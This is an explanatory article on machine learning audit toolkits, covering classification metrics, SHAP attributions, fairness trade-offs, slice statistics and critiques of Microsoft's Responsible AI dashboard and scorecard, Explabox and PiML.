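# Pre-deployment audit toolkits for machine learning models: what they check and whether their results support a decision to deploy

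## What an audit toolkit checks and what its result can say

An audit toolkit is software that runs several kinds of check on a trained machine learning model and reports the results together. Organisations use these toolkits before they deploy a model, while they can still repair or drop it. Most of these models use the recorded facts of a case to predict something that nobody knows yet, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, or that nobody has checked, such as whether a benefit claim contains a false statement. Data scientists use the results to find faults they can fix, and business owners, the people responsible for the lending or hiring, use them to decide whether to release the model.

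An audit result can be useful for investigating a model but useless for deciding whether to deploy it. An unusual number is enough reason for an engineer to investigate. Deploying a model because of a good number requires much more evidence, and how much more depends on what each check computes.

### Held-out data and the confusion matrix

Training starts from labelled cases. For a lender, these are past borrowers, each with a list of features (income, debts, payment record) and a label for the loan's outcome. An algorithm fits a rule, called the model, to most of the cases. The model usually gives a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The remaining cases are held out of training, so the model's performance on them gives some idea of how it will do on new cases. Almost everything in an audit report is calculated from these held-out cases.

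Take an invented model that predicts default, and 10,000 held-out borrowers of whom 1,000 defaulted (a base rate of 10%). The model flags 900 people. Sorting everybody by what the model predicted and what then happened gives four counts, which make up the confusion matrix:

| | Model does not flag | Model flags |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 8,650 true negatives (TN) | 350 false positives (FP) |
| Defaulted | 450 false negatives (FN) | 550 true positives (TP) |

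The model makes 800 errors, or 8%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a model that never flags anybody would make 1,000 errors, or 10%. The textbook chapter *Classification* has a starker version, a classifier that always predicts that a given person will not die in traffic next year. It is hardly ever wrong and has no value. So the toolkits report several other ratios built from the same four counts:

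| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | (TP + FP) / everyone | 9.0% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 3.9% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 45.0% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 61.1% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP), or 1 − PPV | 38.9% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 3.5% |

Three of these rows have the same 350 people in the numerator. A lender can truthfully report either that it wrongly flags 4% of good borrowers or that 39% of its flags are wrong, and the two figures will give an audience quite different impressions of the model.

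All of these ratios treat the label as the truth, but labels often don't mean quite what their names suggest. In the Federal Reserve credit data that *Classification* analyses, the bad outcome is being 90 days late on at least one account, or having a new public record or collection item, which is broader than "default". Using these ratios also assumes that acting on a prediction doesn't change the outcome. If a school helps the students whom a model marks as likely to drop out, and the help works, the model's correct predictions become false positives.

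### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a single prediction among the input features. The usual method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Its rule comes from game theory, where the Shapley value splits a joint payout among the players who earned it. SHAP treats the prediction as the payout and the features as the players.

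Suppose the default model uses only missed payments and debt. Its average prediction over a background set of borrowers is 10%, and its prediction for one applicant is 50%. Shapley values divide this 40-point difference between the two features. If the tool fixes her missed payments at their true value and lets debt vary over the background set, the average prediction is 30%. If it fixes her debt and lets missed payments vary, the average is 16%. If the tool adds missed payments first, they contribute 20 points (10 to 30) and debt contributes another 20 (30 to 50). If it adds debt first, debt contributes 6 points (10 to 16) and missed payments contribute 34 (16 to 50). Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 27 points for missed payments and 13 for debt.

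Leaving debt out lowers the prediction by 20 points, from 50% to 30%, although people often read the 13 as the size of that fall. The two figures differ because the features interact. Debt matters more to this model when the applicant has also missed payments, and the Shapley rule splits that joint effect between the two features. *IDP-PGFE* (2022), a paper on predicting disruptions in fusion experiments, warns against the same misreading, with "NOT" in capitals.

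The same rule applies with more features, but the computation grows very quickly, since 20 features already have more than a million subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general (no known method avoids this kind of growth). The original general-purpose approximations assume that features are independent and that the model is linear. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several ways to reduce the computation, including sampling some of the combinations and using shortcuts for particular kinds of model. For credit models, the independence assumption is the bigger problem because income and debt move together. A tool that varies them separately runs the model on combinations that no real borrower has, and uses the outputs to explain a real borrower's result.

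Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive way of dividing a prediction among the input features has three properties they require, one of which is that the parts add up to the prediction. The proof applies equally to right and wrong predictions, so an attribution doesn't show whether a prediction is right. A small attribution to a sensitive trait also doesn't show that the model makes no use of that trait. *Classification* explains why dropping gender from the inputs tends to achieve little. Many features correlate slightly with gender (visits to pinterest.com were an example in the United States), and enough of them together predict it well, so a model can learn to infer gender from the remaining inputs. The attribution chart for such a model has no bar for gender, but many short bars for features that seem unrelated to it.

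### Comparing groups

Auditors therefore need to measure a model's outputs to tell whether it treats groups differently. Group fairness metrics are the same confusion matrix ratios, calculated for each group and compared.

The simplest comparison does not require outcome data. If a hiring model recommends 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 36%, and the impact ratio is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. Under US employment guidelines that date from 1978, the enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is not a strict cutoff, though people often quote it as one. Under the text in force (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. For example, an employer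 that selects 20 of 40 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.6, but selecting two more women would raise it to 1.0.

The rule itself may be rescinded. According to a bulletin from the law firm Seyfarth, *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026), the commission put rescission of the guidelines on its agenda in early July, though they stay in force until it completes the rulemaking. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is going to the White House for review. The statute itself establishes liability for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another, and Seyfarth notes that the agency cannot remove it. Employers will therefore still have reason to compute the ratio, even if the 0.8 threshold is dropped.

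The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A lender that approves 95% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of about 0.95 on approvals, but it refuses the second group twice as often. Equal selection rates don't rule out unfair treatment either. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen hires do worse, so the company's hiring gives the second group a bad record.

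Such cases are the reason for comparing error rates as well, and here the metrics start to collide. The best-known collision concerned COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the label meant the same thing in both groups, since about the same share of the people who carried it went on to reoffend. Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how this could be, with an equation that follows from the definitions in the table above. Writing p for a group's base rate,

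FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

In her data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a tool finds 60% of future reoffenders in each group and is right in 60% of its flags in each group. Among 1,000 Black defendants, it would flag 510, 204 of them wrongly, which is 42% of the 490 who would not have reoffended. Among 1,000 white defendants, it would flag 390, 156 of them wrongly, which is 26% of the 610 who would not have reoffended. The gap between 42% and 26% follows from the different reoffending rates and the two 60% figures alone.

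The general theorem is this: when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, equal predictive values, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates cannot all hold. "Imperfect" needs some care, because the proof in *Classification* requires that the model make at least some false positives. A model that never flags anyone wrongly has a predictive value of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, and it can miss the same 40% of true cases in each, so all three equalities hold although the model is far from perfect. (They also hold for a model whose flags are all wrong, which nobody wants.) Outside these corners the proof is short. Rearranged, the relation reads

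PPV = (1 − FNR) × p / ((1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

Hold the two error rates fixed and PPV rises with p, so groups with different base rates must have different predictive values.

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) observes that equal predictive value and equal detection of true cases are compatible if false positive rates differ, as they do for the imaginary tool above. Adding more definitions of fairness doesn't help much. *Maximal combinations of fairness definitions* examines seven common ones and finds no compatible set larger than three. Settling for near-equality doesn't help much either. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion theorem for scores without a threshold. They require that a score of 0.3 mean a 30% chance in each group, that people who turn out positive get the same average score in each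 group, and that people who turn out negative do too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true.

An organisation whose groups have different base rates therefore has to choose which gap to tolerate, as Amsterdam had to for its welfare fraud model. The literature does not settle the choice. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false positive rates can mislead, because they depend on how risk is distributed in a group as well as on the quality of the model. In its example, one can equalise the rates by making the scores for Black defendants worse, until they are barely better than random and the court is choosing which Black defendants to detain largely by chance. *Classification* replies that unequal error rates show which groups a model's mistakes harm, and that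 having to report them gives developers a reason to collect better data. Both points seem right, and together they suggest treating a gap in false positive rates as a reason to investigate a model rather than as a target to optimise. Ordinary training often produces nearly equal predictive value without anyone aiming for it, so a test for equal predictive value is easy to pass.

These metrics also can't show what caused a disparity. With a yes-or-no prediction, a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, all of them are calculated from the same eight numbers, which can result from either a spiteful decision maker or an inequality that existed before the decision. *Testing discrimination in practice*, from the same textbook, warns against treating a passed fairness test as a certificate that a system is fair.

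### Robustness tests

A robustness test alters the inputs and records how the output changes. A tester might add 1% to every stated income or blank out the employer field, then run the altered cases through the model, count the decisions that change and measure how far accuracy falls. If adding 1% to income flips 40 decisions in 10,000, all with scores very close to the threshold, there is little cause for concern. If it flips 900, the model's decisions are too sensitive to small changes in income.

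Stability alone doesn't make a model good, since a model that never flags anybody passes every robustness test. A more serious limit is that the tests cover only the alterations the tester chooses. A recession, for example, changes both borrowers' incomes and the default rate at any given income. Altering the inputs of old cases can imitate the first change but can't reveal the second, because the old labels record what happened under the old conditions. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that a model almost never makes decisions about the population that supplied its training data, so this limit matters for most deployments.

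### Slices, and how small is too small

A model can have a low average error rate over 10,000 cases and still be wrong often on some subset of them. Slice analysis looks for such subsets by computing the error rate separately for groups of cases that share some features.

Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 borrowers in the default model example are under 25 with no credit history, and that 80 of the model's 800 errors fall in this slice. The error rate is then 20% for these borrowers and 7.5% for the other 9,600, who account for 720 errors. The slice accounts for 10% of the errors but only 4% of the borrowers. Lowering its error rate to 7.5% would remove 50 errors and bring the overall rate from 8% to 7.5%, a change so small that nobody watching the overall rate would have noticed the problem.

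A confidence interval helps check whether the 20% error rate arose only because this sample of young borrowers was unusually hard to predict. The usual 95% interval for a proportion is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). For 80 errors in 400 the margin is 3.9 points, so the interval runs from about 16 to 24%. Both 7.5% and 8% lie far outside it, which indicates that the fault is real.

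If the slice instead has 30 people and 6 errors, the rate is still 20% and the bar on the chart is the same height. But the margin is now 14 points, giving an interval of about 6 to 34%, so the result cannot show a difference from 8%. The formula is rough for so few cases, but an exact calculation gives about 8 to 39%, which still just includes 8%.

Searching many slices makes this worse. If a model's true error rate were 8% everywhere, a slice of 30 cases would show six or more errors about 3% of the time. A tool that scans 100 slices of that size would find about three of these by chance, and they would appear at the top of its list because it sorts slices from worst to best. A data scientist who investigates them loses some time, but a business owner might hold back the model or order a special rule for the people in those slices because of a chance result. It is just as easy to miss a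 real problem, since a slice of 30 with two errors has an observed error rate of 7% but could well have a true rate of 20%.

The slices that matter most are often small because they combine two traits. *Testing discrimination in practice* recounts Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three did worse on women than on men, and worse on darker faces than on lighter ones. They did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%. Separate charts for gender and skin tone would each have understated the error rate for this group. But each added trait makes the slices smaller, and halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many cases. Auditors who want to examine fine slices have to plan for them when they collect the held-out data.

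### From a result to a decision

These numbers alone don't justify releasing the model or holding it back. Whether a 20% error rate on a slice is a failure depends on the limit, and a team that sees the figure before setting the limit can always choose one that the model meets. Some toolkits provide a place to record limits, and Microsoft's Responsible AI scorecard shows targets beside the measured values. Given the theorem on fairness criteria, a usable standard has to name the metric and the groups. It also has to state how many cases a slice needs before its error rate counts, because error rates from small slices are unreliable.

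A limit on errors makes little sense unless each kind of error is assigned a cost. *Classification* uses an example in which a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good loan earns. The default model misses 450 defaults and turns away 350 good borrowers, which costs 6 × 450 + 350 = 3,050 units. Lowering the threshold reduces the missed defaults to 300 but increases the number of good borrowers turned away to 800. Total errors rise from 800 to 1,100, while the cost falls to 2,600. The lender is better off with the model that makes more errors, though the 450 additional good borrowers it refuses may be worse off.

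People often disagree about how much more harmful a false negative is than a false positive. For reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful. If a false negative is c times as harmful as a false positive, the rule that minimizes expected harm flags everyone whose risk exceeds 1 / (1 + c). That threshold is 28% for a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% for a ratio of 15. These thresholds amount to different penal policies, and more held-out data would not show which one to adopt.

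Whether to deploy a model also depends on the alternatives, including not deploying it. If loan officers misjudge 30% of young applicants without a credit history, a model that misjudges 20% of them is an improvement. But if a second model does the same job and misjudges only 10%, releasing the first is hard to defend. Similarly, under the EEOC's US hiring guidelines, an employer choosing between two substantially equally valid procedures should use the one with less adverse impact. A toolkit that examines one model at a time cannot make these comparisons unless someone supplies the alternatives.

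The last thing a decision needs is the one people ask about least, namely how often the audit itself is wrong. An audit is a classifier whose cases are models, and it has a confusion matrix of its own. The following figures are invented. Suppose that 20% of the models that reach an audit have a serious fault, that the audit catches 60% of those, and that it wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models:

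| | Audit passes | Audit fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Sound | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance of a fault for each column of the table. For a model that passed, it is 0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. Of the 200 models that fail, 120 (60%) have a fault and 80 (40%) do not. A pass therefore lowers the risk of a fault from 20% to 10%, which is useful but still leaves a substantial risk.

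The chance that an audited model has a serious fault depends on how common such faults were before the audit, as well as on the result. If only 5% of models had a serious fault, about 2% of those that pass would have one, and only 24% of those that fail would. If half of all models had one, 31% of those that pass would be faulty. The same audit therefore supports different conclusions at a bank that has rebuilt one scorecard for decades and at a start-up with its first model.

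Whether an audit can change a decision depends on the fault rates and on how the harm from a faulty model compares with the benefit from a sound one. Suppose a sound model brings a benefit of 1 over the alternative and a faulty one does harm H. Releasing the model is better on average when the chance that it is sound exceeds H times the chance that it is faulty. If one model in five is faulty, this holds without an audit when H is below 4, after a pass when H is below 9, and after a fail when H is below two-thirds. The verdict therefore affects the decision only when H is between two-thirds and 9. If a faulty model would do twenty times as much harm as a sound one does good, even a pass from this audit is not enough reason to release it, and if the harm would be slight, even a fail is not enough reason to stop.

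That calculation depends on the 60% and the 10%, and a toolkit cannot produce either figure by examining the model being audited. To get them, someone has to plant known faults in models and count how many the auditors find, or follow models after release and see which of those that passed went wrong.

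## Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard and scorecard

Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard runs most of these checks on a single model and shows the results in one interface. Sameki and Nushi (2021) introduced it as open-source software in *Responsible AI dashboard*. Minsoo (2022), in *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning*, announced its general release on Microsoft's machine learning cloud for November of that year. Most of its parts come from separate packages: Fairlearn compares groups, Error Analysis finds high-error slices, InterpretML explains predictions, DiCE generates counterfactual examples and EconML estimates causal effects. Sameki and Nushi wanted to spare data scientists from switching between these packages. Someone who found a fairness problem with one tool had to move the data and model to another to look for the cause, and the two tools' charts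 were hard to compare.

Microsoft divides debugging into identifying errors, diagnosing them and mitigating them. The dashboard covers the first two stages, and mitigation requires other software. On Azure it accepts only tabular data and models in the format of scikit-learn, a common Python library, and Microsoft tells users to cut their data to 5,000 cases or fewer. Smaller samples make error estimates less precise. If a lender reduces 10,000 held-out cases to 5,000, a subgroup of 400 borrowers shrinks to about 200, and the margin of error on a 20% error rate grows from 3.9 points to 5.5.

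### A readmission model in the first two views

Microsoft's tutorials follow one model through the dashboard. It predicts whether a diabetes patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and the test data cover 994 patients. The training lab *Model Overview* gives these counts (the lab swaps the labels for true positives and true negatives, which the table corrects):

| | Model predicts no return | Model predicts return |
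|---|---|---|
| Did not return | 802 | 9 |
| Returned | 159 | 24 |

The model is right about 826 patients, or 83.1%. But 183 patients returned, and it flagged only 24 of them.

A data scientist would normally start with the data view, which charts how many cases fall into each group or outcome. The counts in Microsoft's tutorial on this view differ slightly from the lab's (41 flags, and outcomes for 996 patients), but they also show that the model flags far fewer patients than return. White patients make up 77% of the test data, African-American patients 19% and Hispanic patients 2%. The chart counts patients, not errors, so it doesn't support the tutorial's conclusion that the model will make many wrong predictions wherever the population is less white. White patients also receive 31 of the 41 flags (76%), which is almost exactly their share of the data. The chart does show that the test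 includes only about 20 Hispanic patients. At 83% accuracy, the margin of error for a group that small is 16 points either way, so the test can hardly measure how well the model works for them.

The next view, model overview, calculates accuracy, error rates and selection rates for each group, along with the largest difference or ratio between any two groups. This model predicts "no return" for nearly everyone, so its accuracy in a group is close to the share of that group who stay out of hospital. Comparing accuracy by race or age therefore mostly compares readmission rates. Comparing false negative rates would show which groups' returns the model misses most often.

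### The error tree

Both of those views depend on the user to think of the right groups, but the error analysis component searches for them. It marks the model's prediction for each test case as right or wrong, then fits a small decision tree that predicts these marks from the input features. The tree splits the cases on the feature that best separates errors from correct predictions, then splits each part again. Each end point, or leaf, is a slice (Microsoft calls it a cohort) with a short description. The default settings in Microsoft's *Generate a Responsible AI insights with YAML and Python* allow three levels of splits and require at least 20 cases in a leaf.

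For the readmission model, the leaf with the highest error rate contains patients who had at least one earlier hospital stay and were taking 12 to 21 medications, according to the filters in the lab *Find model errors*. The leaf with the lowest rate contains patients with no earlier stay, at most six diagnoses and at most 56 lab procedures.

For each leaf, the tree shows the error rate and the error coverage, which Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* defines as the share of all the model's errors that fall in the leaf. The young borrowers in the earlier default example had an error rate of 20% and an error coverage of 10%. A simple relation connects the two:

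cohort's error rate / overall error rate = error coverage / cohort's share of cases.

For the borrowers, 20 / 8 and 10 / 4 both equal 2.5. Coverage helps a team decide where a repair would remove the most errors. It doesn't show that the model does badly on a group, since any large group will account for many of the errors. Microsoft's tutorial on error analysis gets this wrong. It suspects an age bias partly because patients over 60 have high error coverage, though most of the test patients are over 60. (It also notes that age tops a list of features associated with errors, which is better evidence.)

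Small leaves need the same caution as any small slice. The dashboard also uses the same cases to choose the tree's splits and to calculate its error rates, so the worst leaf will tend to look worse than it is. Checking that cohort on a second held-out set would correct for this. The tutorial instead suggests lowering the minimum leaf size to get a more detailed tree.

### Following the cohort

Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* describes how a user can save a leaf of the error tree as a cohort and switch the other views to it. This is the main thing the dashboard adds by combining the separate packages, and it changes what the error tree seems to show for the readmission model.

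*Model Overview* reports that the high-error cohort has an accuracy of 66%, a very low false positive rate and a false negative rate of 75.4%. The false negative rate is even higher across the whole test set, where the model misses 159 of 183 returning patients, or 87%. The model therefore finds a larger share of returning patients in the high-error cohort than it does overall.

The cohort's error rate is high because many of its patients returned. With few false positives, nearly all of its 34% errors must be missed returns. The model missed 75.4% of the cohort's returns, so about 0.34 / 0.754 = 45% of the cohort returned (a little less if there were some false positives), compared with 18% of all patients. A model that rarely flags anyone makes most of its errors where the event is most common, so its error tree mostly shows where the event is common. A hospital that wants to miss fewer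 returns should build the tree on a different metric, which the dashboard allows when it is connected to a running computer.

The same view also suggests that lowering the threshold for flagging patients could help. The median predicted chance of returning is 28% in the cohort and 15% overall, so the model does rank these patients as riskier, but most of those who return still fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them without new data or retraining, but it would also produce more false positives. The tutorials attribute the problem to the small number of returning patients in the data, which may well be part of it too. The lab doesn't discuss the threshold, and its commentary wrongly describes the false negative rate as covering patients whom the model flags but who don't return. If Microsoft's own training material can make this mistake, a business owner reading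 the figures for the first time probably will too.

In Sameki and Nushi's example, the same steps lead to a different fix. Their model predicts whether a house will sell for more than the median price. It is wrong about 11.92% of all houses and 24.35% of large old ones. The model overview shows that it underestimates old houses in particular, missing 37.2% of those that sell above the median, compared with 2.9% for newer houses. The data view then shows that few old houses in the data were expensive. Sameki and Nushi suggest collecting more examples of expensive old houses and retraining. Getting from an error rate to a plausible cause takes three views and almost no extra code, but they could learn whether it is the right cause only by retraining the model and testing it on new cases.

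### Explanations, counterfactuals and causal effects

The interpretability view ranks features by their influence on predictions, for a cohort or for one case. Across all patients, the readmission model relies most on earlier hospital stays, age, the number of diagnoses, earlier emergency visits and the number of medications. Microsoft's tutorial then shows record 882 from the high-error cohort, a patient who was readmitted although the model predicted otherwise. Earlier stays, age, a glucose test and medications pushed the prediction towards readmission, while admission source, earlier emergency visits, gender and insulin pushed it away.

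The tutorial calls this second set of features erroneous because the prediction was wrong. But the same features may push the model's prediction in the same direction for many patients whose predictions are correct. Because gender is in the list, there is still good reason to compare error rates for men and women.

DiCE, the counterfactual component, searches for small changes to a case's inputs that would reverse the prediction. Microsoft's tutorial applies it to a patient with six earlier hospital stays who is predicted to return to hospital. One of the ten alternatives it generates sets the earlier stays and emergency visits to zero, which raises the predicted chance of staying out of hospital to 79.8%. No doctor can act on that, because the stays have already happened. The changes that would reverse a model's prediction can differ from those that would keep the patient well.

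Another of the ten changes the patient's race from African-American to white and sets the earlier stays to zero. Microsoft calls this unrealistic and advises developers to exclude such features from the ones DiCE may vary. That is sensible if the list is going to a patient, but in an audit it discards evidence of whether the prediction depends on race. The data scientist should set the earlier stays to zero and leave race as it was. If the model still predicts a return, the change of race was needed to flip the prediction; otherwise, it was not.

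The last component, EconML, uses historical data to estimate how an outcome would change if somebody intervened. It doesn't examine the model being audited. Roughly, it predicts both the intervention and the outcome from the other recorded features, then measures how the unexplained parts vary together. In the housing example, it estimates that one more garage space would add about $39,600 to the price of a particular house. This view doesn't support switching cohorts, so users can't select the cohort from the error tree here.

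The causal analysis can adjust only for what the data record, so Sameki and Nushi go too far when they write that it stops users from drawing conclusions from relationships that aren't causal. For example, sicker patients take more medications and also return to hospital more often. If the records capture poorly how sick patients are, the analysis may suggest that medications cause readmissions, and a hospital that acted on this could harm patients.

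### The scorecard

The dashboard is mainly for people who build models. Microsoft offers a PDF summary, the Responsible AI scorecard, for the people who approve them. Microsoft's *Use Responsible AI scorecard (preview) in Azure Machine Learning* lists the scorecard's contents: the target values, a description of the data, the model's performance, the cohorts on which it performs best and worst, its most influential features, the fairness results and the causal estimates.

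Microsoft's *Share Responsible AI insights using the Responsible AI scorecard (preview)* recommends that a product manager or business leader give the data team target values, such as a minimum accuracy. The team then generates a scorecard that reports whether the model meets them, which can help the organisation decide whether to deploy the model or improve it further. Each target is a line in a configuration file with a metric, a comparison sign and a number, for example accuracy of at least 0.85. A fairness target sets a limit on the difference or ratio between groups.

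If the business owner writes down the target before anyone sees the results, the data team can't change it to fit the model. The owner is also more likely than the data team to know the consequences of each kind of error, or how many patients the nurses have time to telephone. Azure keeps the scorecard with the registered model, so a risk officer who reviews the decision a year later can read the same figures as the person who made it. The PDF also includes the cohorts where the model performs worst, so an owner who asked only about overall accuracy will still see some of its failures.

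These benefits depend on how people set the targets. In *How to create a Responsible AI dashboard to debug AI models* (Yakubu, 2023), Microsoft demonstrates the toolkit on a readmission model. The data scientist sets the target after training the model, in the same code that produces the report. The target is an accuracy of at least 80%, and Yakubu gives no reason for that number. The model passes with an accuracy of 83.1%. A rule that predicts that no patient will be readmitted would also pass, because it is right about 811 of the 994 patients (81.6%), 15 fewer than the model. With the slightly different counts in the data tutorial, the rule still just passes.

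A target for recall, the share of returning patients whom the model finds, would have exposed this, since the model's recall is 13%. The scorecard supports recall targets, but Yakubu's configuration doesn't include one, and it reports precision and a fairness ratio without setting targets for them. A hospital that planned to check on high-risk patients after discharge could approve this model because of its accuracy and then miss 87% of the patients who return.

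The configuration file also has no field for who set a target, when, or on what evidence, and the software accepts any number. Minsoo's example is a model that scores programmers from 0 to 10, with a target average error of 2 or less. Microsoft's technical documentation reuses the example with a target of 20 or less, which any model would meet if its predictions stay on the scale. The 20 is presumably a typing error, but the same error in a real configuration would let inaccurate models pass.

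Another gap is that Microsoft's documentation describes confidence intervals for the causal estimates, but only a comparison of one number with the target for performance and fairness. An accuracy of 83.1% on 994 cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 81 to 85%, so the readmission model would pass even at the low end. The fairness ratio is more sensitive to a few errors because it compares the groups with the lowest and highest accuracy, and a group can be small. There are only 20 Hispanic patients, so three more errors would lower that group's accuracy by 15 points.

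An owner who wants to apply the four-fifths rule also has to check whether the ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher or the higher by the lower. Microsoft's documentation defines the accuracy ratio as the minimum between any two groups, but the selection rate ratio as the maximum. If the selection rate definition is right, the target should be at most 1.25 rather than at least 0.8.

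The scorecard lacks several things that a deployment decision needs. It doesn't compare the model with current practice or a second model, estimate the consequences of errors, or include results from a pilot. It also has no set of robustness tests like those in the toolkits Explabox and PiML. The scorecard doesn't block deployment by itself. Yakubu explains that a missed performance target produces a warning sign, and the organisation decides whether to go ahead.

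Microsoft also expects teams to use the scorecard in a way that creates a conflict of interest. It tells data scientists to share the scorecard to build trust and gain approval for deployment, so the person who wants approval also chooses which metrics, groups and cohorts to report. An organisation could reduce this problem by having a risk officer write the configuration file before training begins.

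### The toolkit in 2026

Microsoft labels the scorecard a preview and says, "we don't recommend it for production workloads." That warning was still in the scorecard's instructions in December 2025, and Microsoft's product page, *Responsible AI with Azure*, still listed the scorecard as a preview in July 2026, more than three and a half years after the preview began. The warning concerns support and reliability rather than the quality of the metrics, and it doesn't cover the dashboard as a whole, which is generally available. Still, a bank that required the scorecard PDF for its approvals would be relying on a feature for which Microsoft offers no service agreement.

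Microsoft maintains the toolkit but seems to have mostly stopped developing it. The software tracker Snyk dates the latest version of the open-source package, 0.36.0, to July 2024, and DepScope, a similar service, still listed it as the latest in May 2026. SourcePulse's *responsible-ai-toolbox* showed a commit about four weeks old and one new pull request in a month. The related Azure package had a new release in February 2026, according to piwheels' *azureml-responsibleai*. Other companies also use the toolkit, and Alibaba Cloud's *Analyze model errors with the Responsible AI toolbox* shows customers how to run it on Alibaba's cloud, which competes with Microsoft's.

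On Azure, the dashboard has also replaced older features. In Microsoft's *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* (2025), a moderator confirms that Microsoft has removed the explanations tab for models built with AutoML, its automatic training service, and directs users to the dashboard instead. However, according to its published list of limitations, the dashboard doesn't support AutoML models.

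The dashboard remains the relevant product for models that score loans or patients, but generative models need different tests because a chatbot's replies usually have no single correct label to count errors against. The open-source toolbox has dashboards for text and images, but Microsoft has built separate tools for generative applications. Microsoft describes automated evaluations for content and security risks, including indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and the reproduction of protected material. It introduced these evaluations in Azure AI Studio and Azure AI Foundry, which preceded its current platform for models and agents, Microsoft Foundry (Microsoft, 2026).

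There is little evidence that the dashboard improves decisions. Minsoo's main example comes from Northumbria Healthcare, a National Health Service trust in England, where the surgeons Justin Green and Mike Reed developed a model that estimates a patient's risks from a hip or knee operation. According to Minsoo, the dashboard helps consultants see how the model works and gives them confidence that their advice rests on accurate and reliable data. This is a customer testimonial on Microsoft's own blog, and it doesn't report any faults the dashboard revealed, changes to the model or effects on patients. An explanation of a model's predictions also can't establish that its data are accurate. Neither Minsoo nor Sameki and Nushi cite an independent evaluation of the dashboard, though one may exist.

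## Explabox and PiML: toolkits with robustness tests

Explabox and PiML have the robustness tests that Microsoft's scorecard lacks. Explabox audits models that classify or score text, and PiML audits models that use tables of data, such as credit scorecards. Both toolkits need only labelled cases and the model's predictions for these tests, so an auditor can check somebody else's model without seeing how it works inside.

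### Explabox's four steps

Robeer, Bron and colleagues (2025) developed the Explabox toolkit for the Netherlands National Police, where most of them work. The police needed audits that colleagues could repeat and that developers, internal auditors and legal and ethical overseers could all read. Existing packages each covered only part of the job, so Explabox combines the parts in a single workflow and records which data and settings produced each result.

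The workflow has four steps. "Explore" counts the texts and labels in the data and measures text length. "Examine" calculates performance metrics and lists the texts the model got wrong. "Explain" applies SHAP and similar methods to the words of a text and picks out typical texts from the data. "Expose" alters texts or generates new ones to find out what changes the model's predictions or makes it crash.

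### Expose tests on a text classifier

The simplest expose test alters every text in the held-out data and compares the metrics before and after. Explabox's built-in alterations include putting the text in capitals, adding typing errors, deleting characters and repeating the whole text.

A hypothetical classifier sorts 1,000 reports from the public into "fraud" and "other" and gets 900 right. After a tester adds typing errors to the reports, it gets 880 right. Accuracy has fallen by only 2 percentage points, but 60 predictions may have changed, 40 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. To measure how stable the predictions are, the tester should count these changes as well as compare the metrics.

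An invariance test uses a template instead of existing texts. The tester writes a sentence with gaps, lists what may fill them and states the label that every version should get. Explabox then returns the percentage of versions that got this label, along with the ones that did not. For the fraud classifier, the template could be "I paid [name] from [city] for a phone that never arrived", and every version should come out as fraud. Suppose the tester lists 100 cities and runs the template once with the name Jan de Vries and once with Mehmet Yılmaz:

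| Name in the template | Sentences | Labelled "fraud" | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan de Vries | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Mehmet Yılmaz | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 200 | 188 | 12 |

For at least eight cities, the classifier changed its prediction when only the name changed, despite an overall success rate of 94%. This is a clear fault that the held-out data might never have revealed, since real reports seldom come in pairs that differ by one name. Explabox can also average the classifier's scores over the generated sentences, which could show an effect of the name that is too small to change any labels.

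The result depends on the tester's expectation being right. Explabox's *Example Usage* tests a classifier of patients' drug reviews with a template that can produce a review in which a friend "dislikes this medicine", followed by "It is not terrible!" The expected label is negative, though a reasonable reader might call that review neutral. The demonstration also has a template whose reviews should all be classified as positive. Using both templates catches a classifier that gives every text the same label.

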